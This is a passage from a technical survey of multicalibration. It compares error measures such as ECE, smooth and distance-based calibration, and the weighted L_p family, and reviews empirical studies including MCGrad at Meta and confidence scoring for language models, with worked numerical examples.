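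Degree 2 still misses some patterns of error. Suppose a group has 100 members predicted at 0.3, 200 at 0.5 and 100 at 0.7, in a population of 1,000. Their actual rates are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, so the bucket biases are +0.01, −0.02 and +0.01. The biases sum to 0, and so do their products with the predictions. The predictor therefore passes at degree 2, although the group's ECE is 0.040. A hospital that used these predictions to hold beds for patients with a risk of at least 55% would hold none for the 200 members predicted at 0.5, although their actual rate is 0.6.

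The advantage of low degrees is greatest for outcomes with several categories, such as a choice among ten diagnoses, because buckets must then divide up every combination of predicted probabilities. Gopalan and colleagues give upper bounds on the number of examples needed to reach the same degree-k guarantee with l categories. The bound grows as 1/α⁴ if the algorithm aims for that guarantee directly and as 1/α^(4(l+1)) if it uses full multicalibration, which is 1/α⁴⁴ for ten categories. Since these are upper bounds, the real difference may be smaller.

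Smooth multicalibration removes the jump. A smooth weight can differ by at most 0.002 between the predictions 0.499 and 0.501, so the error is about 0.0005 instead of 0.501. In general, changing the predictions by δ on average raises the smooth error by at most 3δ.

But smooth error gives a weaker guarantee for decisions. Someone who acts whenever the prediction is above 0.5 would be wrong about everyone in this example. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) show in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* that, in general, predictions with almost no smooth error can still lead to such losses. Building on earlier work, they recommend adding random noise to predictions before acting on them. If we add a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05 here, decisions are right 49% of the time, about as often as random ones.

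### Distance to calibration

Błasiok and colleagues also proposed judging the different measures against the distance to calibration, which is the smallest average change in the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated. For the predictions of 0.499 and 0.501, this distance is 0.001. The ECE is never smaller than the distance to calibration, but it can be hundreds of times larger.

The distance to the nearest calibrated predictor depends on facts about people that a list of predictions and outcomes omits, because that predictor may give different values to people who now share a prediction. Błasiok and colleagues prove that such a list determines the distance only up to a square root. Smooth calibration error is within a factor of two of the smallest distance consistent with the list. If that smallest distance is 0.0001, their general bound allows a true distance as large as 0.04.

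According to *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026), computing the exact calibration distance is NP-hard even with the individual facts, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. The number of examples needed to estimate the distance grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of distinct kinds of individuals.

### Distance to multicalibration

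*Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* (Derhake, Devic and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to groups. It compares several definitions by whether each shows how much the predictions must change to become multicalibrated and whether it can be estimated from data.

The worst-group distance is the largest of the groups' distances to calibration, each multiplied by the group's share of the population. If all members in each bucket of the patient example have the same true risk, the nearest calibrated predictions for them are 0.40 and 0.30. These differ from the original predictions by an average of 0.15 per member, or 0.030 after weighting, the same as the members' ECE.

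The distance to multicalibration is the smallest average change that makes the predictions calibrated in all groups at once. It can be much larger than the change needed for each group separately, because the best change for one group may conflict with the best change for another. Derhake and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of people, whose true probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 + α. One group contains the first two types, the other contains the last two, and everyone receives a prediction of 0.5.

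If α is 0, the average outcome in both groups is 0.5, so the predictor is multicalibrated and the distance is 0. If α is 0.001, the second group's average is 0.5005. The second type could receive 0.5 to match the first group or 0.5005 to match the second, but not both. The only predictions calibrated in both groups are the true probabilities, which differ from 0.5 by an average of 0.30, even though the worst-group distance is only 0.0003.

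Estimating this distance requires knowing whether α is exactly 0. Measuring the third type's outcome rate with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 160,000 people of that type, and α could be smaller than 0.001, so no finite sample is enough in general. The worst-group distance changes only slightly when the true probabilities do, so estimating it doesn't require knowing whether α is exactly 0. However, a small worst-group distance does not guarantee that a multicalibrated predictor is close.

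Derhake and colleagues remove the jump with a third definition, which takes the largest distance that can result from a vanishingly small change in the true probabilities. In the example, this gives 0.30 even when α is 0. They prove that if the groups cover the whole population, this value equals the distance to a predictor calibrated in every group and every intersection of groups. In the example, the intersection contains only the second type, so its prediction must be 0.2.

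One can calculate this third distance by dividing the population into pieces, each made up of people who belong to exactly the same groups, and averaging the pieces' distances to calibration, weighted by their shares of the population. Bucketed error therefore gives an upper limit, which is the sum of the pieces' ECEs, plus the bucket width if each bucket contains several predictions. For the patients, the pieces are members and others, each with an ECE of 0.030, so an average change of 0.060 is enough.

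The number of pieces can double with each added group, so 20 groups can produce about a million. Derhake and colleagues show that the data needed can then grow exponentially. In their example, everyone receives a prediction of 0.5 and each piece contains one type of person. The distance is 0 if every type has a 50% chance of the outcome, and 0.5 if half the types always have the outcome and the rest never do. These two cases are almost impossible to tell apart until the sample contains two people of the same type.

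A moderate sample is enough for a rough estimate when there are only a few pieces and each holds a reasonable share of the population. The estimate has the same square-root gap as in ordinary calibration, so for two pieces, an estimate of 0.0001 guarantees only that the distance is below about 0.06, before allowing for sampling error. Weakening the condition does not necessarily help. Derhake and colleagues found that the distance to low-degree multicalibration can jump in the same way, although the low-degree error is easy to estimate.

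## Multicalibration measured on real data, 2024–2026

Each correction that a multicalibration algorithm makes requires data that could instead be used to train a better predictor. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, made the first large comparison of these two uses.

### The 2024 comparison

Hansen and colleagues compared three ways to use a fixed amount of data:

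- Train a model on all of it.
- Hold some back to recalibrate the model for the population as a whole. Platt scaling does this by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's scores, and isotonic regression by fitting a curve that never decreases.
- Hold some back for a multicalibration algorithm, either the original one by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues or one of the game-based algorithms of Haghtalab and colleagues.

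The study used nine datasets: five tabular (income, bank marketing, credit card default, mortgage applications and medical visits), two of text and two of images. Each dataset had between 10 and 20 overlapping groups, such as "Black women" or "married, over 60", each with at least 0.5% of the data. For the tabular datasets, the study held back between 5% and 100% of the training examples. The experiments included more than 45,000 runs of the multicalibration algorithms.

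They measured error as the largest calibration error of any group, averaging each group's error over its own members, so a group with 0.5% of the data counted as much as one with 70%. They computed it once with ten equal buckets and once with smooth ECE, which averages over nearby predictions instead of using buckets.

These are the bucketed errors for the medical dataset, with the best settings found for each method:

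| Model | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | Hébert-Johnson algorithm | Haghtalab algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.106 | 0.108 | 0.122 | 0.088 |
| Logistic regression | 0.106 | 0.109 | 0.122 | 0.114 |
| Random forest | 0.094 | 0.089 | 0.122 | 0.106 |
| Decision tree | 0.261 | 0.196 | 0.122 | 0.156 |
| Support vector machine | 0.376 | 0.231 | 0.122 | 0.156 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.544 | 0.128 | 0.122 | 0.156 |

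The first three models were already well calibrated overall, and multicalibration did not improve their smooth ECE by a statistically significant amount. The other three improved a great deal, but isotonic regression achieved nearly all of the gain for naive Bayes.

The Hébert-Johnson algorithm has the same error and the same accuracy, 83.5%, in every row, most likely because the best setting used all the data for the correction and left none for training the model. About 17% of people in this dataset have the outcome, so predicting "no" for everyone would be right about 83% of the time. The neural network was right 86.4% of the time. The corrected predictor therefore had low calibration error but very little ability to distinguish people who have the outcome from those who don't.

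On the income, marketing and credit datasets, multicalibration lowered the worst-group error of the well-calibrated models by at most 0.01. On the mortgage data, it lowered the error by 0.03 to 0.07. The neural network's worst-group error on the mortgage data was lowest when 40% of the data was used for multicalibration, but its accuracy was highest when only 10% was. The difference in accuracy was about 2%. Using the same data for both training and multicalibration removes the need to split it, but on the credit data this often raised the worst-group error by 0.05 to 0.10.

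Multicalibration helped more with text and images. The Hébert-Johnson algorithm lowered the worst-group smooth ECE in five of six experiments. In the best case, a model for images of lymph node tissue, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression helped in four of the six. For a model that detected toxic comments, isotonic regression reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.032, while both multicalibration algorithms reduced it only to 0.043.

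Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first and then checking the worst group. Isotonic regression has no settings to tune, whereas searching for good multicalibration settings took one to two hours with 100,000 examples, and the best settings varied by dataset and model.

Their results also show that the choice of measure can change the ranking. For the support vector machine in the table, isotonic regression lowered the worst-group error from 0.376 to 0.231 when measured with buckets but raised it from 0.186 to 0.218 when measured with smooth ECE, although the increase was within the variation between runs. The two measures rarely disagreed on datasets with more than 100,000 examples. The medical dataset has only about 11,000 people, and its smallest possible group has about 55, so some of the worst-group error is probably sampling noise.

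Other researchers have since extended these tests. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) responds to the weak results on tabular data by adding photographs of faces and skin lesions, and it uses about 50 groups for each census task. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) considers data that do not record group membership, so another model has to estimate it. Using census data and chest X-rays, it shows that correcting predictions for the estimated groups lowers an upper limit on the error in the true groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) measures and corrects the error on real data with only weak labels, which give incomplete information about the true outcomes.

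### How MCGrad finds groups

The strongest challenge to the 2024 findings came from Meta, where engineers often struggled to say which groups a model should protect. *MCGrad* describes an algorithm of the same name that needs only a list of features, such as age and country, to find miscalibrated groups.

The algorithm relies on gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, and gradient boosting adds many small trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. MCGrad proceeds as follows:

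1. Add each person's current prediction to the list of features.
2. Fit boosted trees that adjust the predictions to lower the log loss, the average of −log(probability given to what actually happened).
3. Rescale the result slightly, because boosting deliberately takes steps that are too small.
4. Repeat with the new predictions until the log loss on held-out data stops falling.

Including the prediction among the features makes this a method for multicalibration. In the patient example, a tree could split first on whether the prediction is above 0.4 and then on whether the patient is in the group. Its four end points, or leaves, would be the same four cells that the original algorithm corrected. Nobody has to name the group in advance, as long as the data include group membership.

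Correcting the predictions creates new buckets, which may also need correcting. When MCGrad stopped after one round, its multicalibration error more than doubled on 6 of 11 public datasets. But too many rounds overfit the sample. If the first round doesn't improve log loss on held-out data, MCGrad keeps the original predictions. In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) proved that the changes between rounds become small as the rounds continue, and their experiments confirmed that the algorithm needs early stopping.

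As another safeguard, MCGrad by default requires each leaf to hold at least 160 people, whose values of v(1 − v) must sum to at least 20. Reaching that sum takes 80 people with predictions of 0.5 but about 2,000 with predictions of 0.01. In a sample of only 1,000 patients, no leaf could isolate the 100 members in either bucket, so MCGrad might leave their errors uncorrected. These minimums matter much less for datasets as large as Meta's.

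### MCGrad's error measure and public tests

*MCGrad* measures error with the Kuiper statistic of Guy and colleagues, which is the largest net error over any interval of predictions. Like them, it divides each group's statistic by a standard deviation, but it does not multiply the result by the standard deviation for the whole population:

Multicalibration error = largest over groups of (Kuiper statistic of g) / σ_g, where σ_g = √(Σ v(1 − v)) / n_g

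The sum runs over the n_g people in the group. For the 200 members in the patient example, σ is √40/200 = 0.032, so their statistic of 0.10 is 3.2 standard deviations. For the 800 others, the statistic is 0.025 and σ is 0.016, which gives 1.6 standard deviations. A perfectly calibrated predictor also averages about 1.6 standard deviations on one large group, so only the members' result suggests a real error.

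The measure reflects the strength of the evidence for miscalibration, not the size of the error. With 100 times as many patients and the same admission rates, the members' score would rise from 3.2 to 32. The measure also gives less weight to small groups, because a group one-hundredth the size needs an error ten times as large to get the same score.

The public tests started from a logistic regression model on each of the 11 datasets, which ranged from 11,000 to 3.2 million people. They evaluated each method first on a very large collection of groups generated from the features, then on the groups Hansen and colleagues named. The table shows the average reduction in multicalibration error. DFMC is the algorithm from *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*.

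| Method | Generated groups | Named groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| DFMC | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| Hébert-Johnson algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |

MCGrad did best on 10 of the 11 datasets with the generated groups, but on only 5 with the named ones. DFMC and the Hébert-Johnson algorithm need a list of groups to correct, and here that list contained only the named groups. The results for the generated groups therefore test these two methods mostly on groups that were not on their list. On the named groups, where both DFMC and MCGrad had the information they needed, DFMC almost matched MCGrad.

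MCGrad makes predictions much faster than DFMC and the Hébert-Johnson algorithm when there are many groups. With 1,000 groups, it took about 0.02 milliseconds per prediction, while DFMC took 1.3 and Hébert-Johnson took 5.

According to *MCGrad*, these results contradict two findings of Hansen and colleagues, that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration may reduce accuracy. MCGrad lowered the log loss by an average of 10.4% and did not raise it on any dataset. But logistic regression doesn't capture combinations of features unless somebody adds them, which leaves a lot for trees to improve, so some of the gain may come from using a more capable model. Hansen and colleagues found the smallest benefits with neural networks and random forests, which the public tests of MCGrad did not include. Isotonic regression also remained the best method for calibration over the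 whole population.

### Results at Meta

Meta also tested MCGrad on models already in use. On one platform, engineers ran live comparisons for 27 boosted-tree models with Platt scaling. For 24 of them, replacing Platt scaling with MCGrad gave a statistically significant improvement in the metric the platform used for that model, and Meta adopted the new versions. These results are harder to attribute to a weak starting model.

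On a second platform, the baseline was the same models without MCGrad, rather than Platt scaling. In the first period, MCGrad improved log loss for 88.7% of more than 120 models and ECE for 86.0%. In a later period with 65 models, it improved log loss for 80.3% and ECE for 86%. The median model's ECE fell by 54% in the first period and 58% in the second, while its log loss fell by only about 1% in each.

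Some models got worse despite the early stopping. In the later period, ECE rose by at least 26% for a tenth of them. The engineers examined a sample of the failures from the platform and traced most of them to mistakes in setting up the data, such as training and test sets drawn from different populations.

These commercial gains are not evidence of fairness, because the ECE here covers each model's whole population and Meta published no errors by group for these models. A model's overall log loss and ECE can both improve while its predictions for a small group get worse. The results do show that the method is practical at a large scale and usually makes predictions more accurate, which engineers required before they would use it.

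### Rounding only once

LSBoost rounds the predictions to a grid at every iteration, so a poorly chosen grid can make them worse each time. MCGrad avoids this because its trees choose where to divide the predictions. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) analyzes a general version of this approach. It contains proofs but no experiments, so it doesn't show whether the method performs better than earlier ones on real data.

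In each round, the algorithm searches a class of update rules that take a person's features and current prediction and return a new prediction. It accepts the best rule if this lowers the squared error by at least α, and otherwise stops. As in earlier algorithms, the drop in squared error limits the number of updates, here to 1/α. The algorithm divides the predictions into K equal buckets only after the last update, then replaces each prediction with the average prediction in its bucket. K can therefore be tuned after training if the update rules are flexible enough.

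The guarantee depends on what the update rules can do. If they can only shift a group's predictions by the same amount everywhere, the result is multiaccuracy. If they can shift a group's predictions in one bucket and leave the rest alone, the ECE of every group is at most

K√α + 1/K

If they can also raise predictions in some buckets while lowering them in others, the limit improves to

√α + 1/K

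In the patient example, one update of this last kind lowers members' predictions by 0.15 in the upper bucket and raises them by 0.15 in the lower. This reduces the squared error by 0.0045, whereas the best update to a single bucket reduces it by 0.004. The advantage grows with the number of buckets, because one update can correct many small errors at once. To guarantee an ECE of 0.02 with 100 buckets, the flexible rules require an α of 0.0001 and at most 10,000 updates, while the single-bucket rules require an α of 0.00000001 and at most 100 million updates.

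The final rounding is necessary in general. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon describe a population in which the outcome rate rises steadily with a feature but alternates between slightly above and slightly below that trend over very narrow ranges of the feature. Simple update rules learn the trend and miss the alternation, so almost every unrounded prediction is wrong by about the size of the alternation. Rounding puts people from many of these narrow ranges into each bucket, where the errors cancel.

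This method does not necessarily need less data than earlier ones, because more buckets require more complicated update rules, which take more examples to learn. The error measure is the largest ECE of any group, averaged over the whole population, so small groups count only in proportion to their size. Haimovich and colleagues instead bounded an average over many tests, which allows a large error in one group if the others are accurate. On that measure, a method with a large error in one group could rank above one with moderate errors in all groups.

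### Confidence in language models' answers

Language models often give false answers that sound as convincing as true ones, so users would benefit from a reliable probability that each answer is correct. Multicalibration requires groups, but questions do not come with recorded attributes such as age or sex. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) formed groups by clustering questions with similar meanings and by asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it concerned mathematics. The starting score was the probability the model assigned to "True" when asked whether its own answer was correct.

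A version of the Hébert-Johnson algorithm overfitted because its cells often held few examples. A modified algorithm uses all examples above or below a given confidence instead of one narrow bucket, fits a curve to each set instead of adding a constant, and stops when the error on held-out data no longer falls.

The tests covered four language models and six sets of questions. They used Roth's error measure for groups, which is the average squared conditional bias of a group's members. The limit on this error is looser for smaller groups, so a group with 1% of the data may have ten times the squared error of a group with 10%.

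The modified algorithm had the lowest squared calibration error on 10 of 16 topics from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It also had the lowest average error, and its error on its worst topic was lower than any other method's. For ethics, it lowered the squared error from 0.178 to 0.019, so the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, which is the square root of that error, fell from about 0.42 to 0.14. Simple recalibration of all questions together did best on four topics, including religion, where its error was 0.033 compared with the modified algorithm's 0.064.

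The ranking of the methods also changed with the measure. On MMLU, a regression designed only for multiaccuracy had a slightly lower overall squared error (0.2239) than the modified algorithm (0.2254), though the groups in that test came from clustering instead of yes-or-no questions.

Well-calibrated scores may do little to separate right answers from wrong ones, and this evidently happened on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems. Four quite different methods all had an accuracy of 77.79% and a squared error of about 0.173. Giving every answer the same 22% chance of being correct would produce those figures, since 0.2221 × 0.7779 = 0.173.

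In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) added groups based on the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Another language model labels each piece of reasoning, for example by whether it expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or considers several plausible answers.

The main example closely resembles that of the patients in the 0.6 bucket. Among answers about computer security with a confidence of 70–80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct, so the predictor seemed well calibrated. But only 50.0% were correct when the reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. A family of groups based only on topics could not reveal this difference.

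With Qwen3-8B on four question sets, adding the reasoning groups lowered overall squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone. Calibration error for the average topic and the worst topic stayed about the same, so a comparison based on topic calibration would have shown almost no benefit. The definition again uses squared error with a looser tolerance for smaller groups.

The labels must have a consistent relationship with the model's mistakes, but they do not have to describe how the model reached its answer. That relationship may change if developers train the model differently. Fedorova and colleagues avoid one cause of such changes by never using the calibrated scores as a training reward.

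### How group weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose a predictor gives each of 10,000 people a probability of 0.5. In a group of 100, the outcome rate is 30%, so the error is 0.20 per member. In a separate group of 5,000, the rate is 46% and the error is 0.04 per member. One method corrects only the small group, and another only the large one. The table gives each group's error before correction.

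| Error measure | Studies that define error this way | Group of 100 | Group of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error per member | Hansen and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Net error in standard deviations | *MCGrad* | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Squared error per member × group's share | Detommaso and colleagues; Fedorova and colleagues | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| Absolute error per member × group's share | Globus-Harris and Livni Navon | 0.002 | 0.020 |

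The method that corrects the small group is better by Hansen and colleagues' measure, because it leaves a maximum error of 0.04 instead of 0.20, but the method that corrects the large group is better by the other three measures.

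## The weighted L_p family and what the choice of p means, 2025–2026

A measure of multicalibration error must weight the groups and combine each group's errors from different buckets. The studies on real data added absolute errors, averaged squared errors or took the largest net error. In 2025, theorists began to treat the sum of absolute errors and the sum of squared errors as two cases of one formula with a parameter p. The larger p is, the more a large error counts relative to a small one.

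### The definition

For any p of at least 1, the weighted L_p multicalibration error is

max over g of Σ_v |B(v,g)|^p / π_v^(p−1)

The L_p error is the largest total for any group in the family. A group's total is a sum over the buckets that contain anyone, where each bucket contributes the absolute value of its bias raised to the power p, divided by its mass raised to the power p − 1.

The sum is easier to interpret with the bucket mass moved to the front:

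Σ_v π_v · r_v^p, where r_v = |B(v,g)| / π_v

The error ratio r_v is the group's net error in a bucket divided by the mass of the whole bucket, including people outside the group. In the patients' upper bucket, the members' bias of 0.020 divided by the bucket mass of 0.5 gives an error ratio of 0.04. In the lower bucket, the ratio is 0.010/0.5 = 0.02. The formula averages the p-th power of this ratio over the whole population.

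At p = 1, the bucket mass cancels and the sum is the group's ECE. At p = 2, each term is B(v,g)²/π_v, so the sum is the weighted squared error that Globus-Harris and colleagues linked to boosting.

Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Swap Multicalibration and Swap Omniprediction*, wrote the error for a general exponent but mainly studied 1 and 2. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties*, proved results for every exponent. Both papers consider online forecasting, in which a forecaster makes one prediction at a time for T rounds and learns each outcome before the next round. If n_v is the number of rounds with prediction v, the online error is

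max over g of Σ_v n_v · | (1/n_v) · Σ g(x_t)(y_t − v) |^p

where the inner sum runs over the rounds t with prediction v. This is a total over the rounds, and dividing it by T gives the earlier formula for those T individuals. If the 1,000 patients arrived one at a time, the members' online error would be 30 at p = 1 and 1 at p = 2, instead of 0.030 and 0.001.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* applies the measure to predictors learned from a fixed sample, including randomized predictors, which draw their output for each individual from a distribution. For randomized predictors, the formula replaces the indicator 1{prediction = v} with the probability of drawing v. A patient who receives a prediction of 0.6 with probability 0.7 and 0.2 with probability 0.3 counts as 0.7 of a person in the 0.6 bucket and 0.3 of a person in the 0.2 bucket.

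### Rooted error

For the members in the patient example, the error at p = 4 is 0.5 × 0.04⁴ + 0.5 × 0.02⁴ = 0.00000136. This is much smaller than the ECE of 0.030 for the same predictor. Error ratios are at most 1, so raising them to a higher power makes them smaller.

A fixed tolerance therefore becomes looser as p rises. A tolerance of 0.01 allows an error ratio of up to 0.01 in every bucket at p = 1, 0.10 at p = 2 and 0.32 at p = 4. The earlier ten-bucket predictor, whose predictions for members were wrong by 0.50 in every bucket, has an error ratio of 0.10 in each. It fails at p = 1, just passes at p = 2 and passes easily at p = 4.

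Taking the p-th root puts every p back on the scale of a probability. The result is the rooted error:

| p | Weighted L_p error, members | Rooted error | Upper bucket's share of the weighted L_p error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.0300 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.0316 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.00000136 | 0.0341 | 94% |
| Limit as p grows | – | 0.0400 | 100% |

As p increases, the rooted error rises from the average error ratio, 0.030, toward the largest, 0.04. For the ten-bucket predictor, it is 0.100 at every p because every bucket has the same error ratio.

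Even rooted errors are comparable only if group membership is encoded with the same numbers. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, uses +1 for members and −1 for everyone else, instead of 1 and 0. In the upper bucket, the patient predictor overpredicts members and underpredicts everyone else by the same total, so with this encoding the two biases add up to 0.040 instead of cancelling. This is double the bias under the 1 and 0 encoding, and the lower bucket's bias doubles too. As a result, the rooted error doubles at every p, and the unrooted error grows by a factor of 2^p.

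### Why ECE never exceeds the rooted error

A limit on the rooted error at any p is also a limit on ECE. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves this with Hölder's inequality, which generalizes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality used earlier for p = 2. It states that for non-negative numbers a_v and b_v and any p above 1,

Σ a_v·b_v ≤ (Σ a_v^p)^(1/p) × (Σ b_v^q)^(1/q), where q = p/(p − 1)

The proof splits each bucket bias into two factors:

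a_v = |B(v,g)| / π_v^((p−1)/p) and b_v = π_v^((p−1)/p)

Their product is |B(v,g)|, so the left side of the inequality is the group's ECE. On the right, a_v^p is |B(v,g)|^p / π_v^(p−1), which makes the first factor the group's rooted error. Since b_v^q is just π_v, and the bucket masses add up to 1, the second factor is 1. This leaves

ECE of g ≤ rooted error of g

The inequality holds for every group, so the largest ECE in the family is at most the largest rooted error, even if the two maxima occur in different groups.

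Guaranteeing an ECE of 0.02 this way requires a weighted L_p error of at most 0.02^p, which is 0.00000016 at p = 4. For p above 1, Hölder's inequality shows that the rooted error never falls as p rises. A rooted error of 0.02 is therefore a stronger guarantee at p = 4 than at p = 2.

The weighted L_p error also has an upper bound. Each of its terms equals |B(v,g)| × r_v^(p−1), so the total is at most the ECE times the (p − 1)th power of the largest error ratio. For the patients at p = 2, the error must lie between 0.030² = 0.0009 and 0.030 × 0.04 = 0.0012, and its actual value is 0.001.

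### Spread and concentrated errors

Suppose two predictors each put a tenth of the population in each of ten buckets, and the only group is everyone. The error ratio is then the size of the ordinary conditional bias. The first predictor is wrong by 0.02 in every bucket, while the second is wrong by 0.20 in one bucket and exactly right in the other nine.

| p | Error, 0.02 in every bucket | Error, 0.20 in one bucket | Rooted error, 0.02 in every bucket | Rooted error, 0.20 in one bucket |
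|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.00000016 | 0.00016 | 0.02 | 0.112 |
| Limit as p grows | – | – | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The spread error is 0.02^p and the concentrated error is 0.1 × 0.20^p, so the concentrated error is 10^(p−1) times as large. The predictors tie at p = 1, but the concentrated error is ten times as large at p = 2 and a thousand times as large at p = 4.

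Equivalently, a bias of 0.02 in every bucket counts as much as a bias of 0.20 in a single bucket at p = 1, 0.063 at p = 2 or 0.036 at p = 4.

The choice of p also determines which corrections are worth making. In a bucket holding 10% of the data, reducing the bias by 0.01 lowers the ECE (p = 1) by 0.001, whether the bias was large or small. At p = 2, reducing the bias from 0.20 to 0.19 lowers the error by 0.00039, while reducing it from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the error by only 0.00003. A developer who could make only one of these corrections would have no reason to prefer either at p = 1, but a strong reason to correct the larger bias at p = 2.

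The choice of p can also change which group has the worst error. Suppose one group has an error ratio of 0.03 in all ten buckets, and another has a ratio of 0.10 in one bucket and zero in the rest. By ECE, the first group is worse, at 0.03 against 0.01. At p = 2, the second group is slightly worse, with a rooted error of 0.032 against 0.030, and at p = 4 it is clearly worse, at 0.056 against 0.030.

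### Rare buckets and the limit of large p

A bucket with mass π and error ratio r contributes π·r^p to the weighted L_p error. If no other bucket has any error, the rooted error is π^(1/p) × r. As p grows, π^(1/p) approaches 1 however small the bucket is, so its mass matters less and less. Suppose that 1% of the population is in a bucket where predictions are wrong by 0.50, and all the other predictions are right:

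| p | Rooted error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.158 |
| 10 | 0.315 |
| Limit as p grows | 0.500 |

In general, the large-p limit is the largest error ratio of any group in any bucket, max |B(v,g)|/π_v. The older maximum used by Gupta and colleagues and Haghtalab and colleagues, max |B(v,g)|, does not divide by the bucket mass. In the example above, it is 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005, a hundredth of the large-p limit. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) gives the older formula with true probabilities in place of outcomes, a substitution that does not change the average.

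The names can cause confusion, because the symbol L_∞ would naturally mean the limit of the L_p family. But when *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* lists earlier results, it uses L_∞ for the older maximum. For the members in the patient example, the possible maximums are:

| Maximum | Formula | Value for members |
|---|---|---|
| Older maximum | max \|B(v,g)\| | 0.020 |
| Limit of the weighted L_p family | max \|B(v,g)\|/π_v | 0.04 |
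| Largest conditional bias | max \|B(v,g)\|/(members' share of the population in bucket v) | 0.20 |

If the group is the whole population, the last two are equal. The limit is then the maximum calibration error, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes in discussing the L_p family for ordinary calibration.

Splitting a bucket into smaller ones with nearly identical predictions lowers the older maximum. The weighted L_p error, like ECE, stays the same at every p if the split does not change the error ratio.

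*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests using the maximum calibration error where large errors are especially harmful, since an average can hide them. But the largest error often comes from a bucket with very little data. *h-calibration* (2025) leaves this measure out of its experiments for that reason, and because the result depends heavily on how one draws the buckets.

Sampling noise inflates the measured error more at higher values of p, even if all buckets are the same size. For the perfect predictor tested earlier on 10,000 people in 100 buckets, noise alone produces an apparent rooted error of about 0.04 at p = 1, 0.05 at p = 2 and 0.07 at p = 4. The largest gap in any bucket, also due to noise, is typically about 0.14.

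At any finite p, however, a rare bucket can add only a little to the unrooted error. Its bias is never larger than its mass, so |B(v,g)|^p / π_v^(p−1) is at most π_v. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* uses this bound to set aside buckets that are too light to estimate. If 100 buckets each hold less than 0.00001 of the population, together they add less than 0.001 to the unrooted error at every finite p. Taking the pth root raises that limit to about 0.03 at p = 2 and 0.18 at p = 4.

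### Small groups

It might seem that a larger p would protect minorities, since it gives more weight to large errors. But the formula raises the error ratio to the power p, and non-members dilute that ratio. If a group makes up a share s of a bucket and has a conditional bias of size b there, its error ratio is s·b and it contributes

π_v · (s·b)^p

Raising p therefore gives more weight to a large bias but less to a small share. For example, in a bucket with mass 0.1, a majority group might make up 80% of the bucket and have a conditional bias of 0.05, while a minority group makes up 5% and has a conditional bias of 0.40, eight times as large.

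| p | Majority's contribution | Minority's contribution | Majority ÷ minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.00016 | 0.00004 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.000000256 | 0.000000016 | 16 |

The minority contributes less at every p, and its relative contribution shrinks as p rises. If all ten buckets followed this pattern, the rooted error would be 0.02 for the minority and 0.04 for the other group at every p, so changing p would never make the minority the worst group.

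In the patient example, no value of p distinguishes the members from the others, because their bucket biases are equal in size.

A larger p helps a small group if the predictor puts its members in buckets of their own. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population and its predictions are wrong by 0.50. If its members make up 1% of every bucket, the error ratio in each bucket is 0.005, and so is the rooted error at every p. If they alone fill one bucket, the rooted error is still 0.005 at p = 1 but rises to 0.05 at p = 2 and 0.16 at p = 4. The members' predictions are equally inaccurate in both cases, so the difference comes only from who shares their buckets.

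Dividing by the group's own mass in each bucket, instead of the whole bucket's mass, would change the contribution to π_v·s·b^p, so the group's share s would enter to the first power for every p. For the members, who make up a fifth of each bucket, this version is 5 times as large as the standard one at p = 2 and 125 times at p = 4. The two versions are equal at p = 1, so ECE is the only metric in the family for which this choice doesn't matter.

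Some weighting by size is hard to avoid. Derhake and colleagues point out that an extremely rare group could determine the largest unweighted error even though no sample of reasonable size would reveal it. Another option is to keep the standard formula and set a stricter limit for smaller groups, as in the square-root rule of Haghtalab and colleagues.

### Choosing p

Derhake and colleagues observe that people who use multicalibration have little guidance on how to measure it. There are some mathematical reasons to prefer particular values of p, depending on what harm the errors do.

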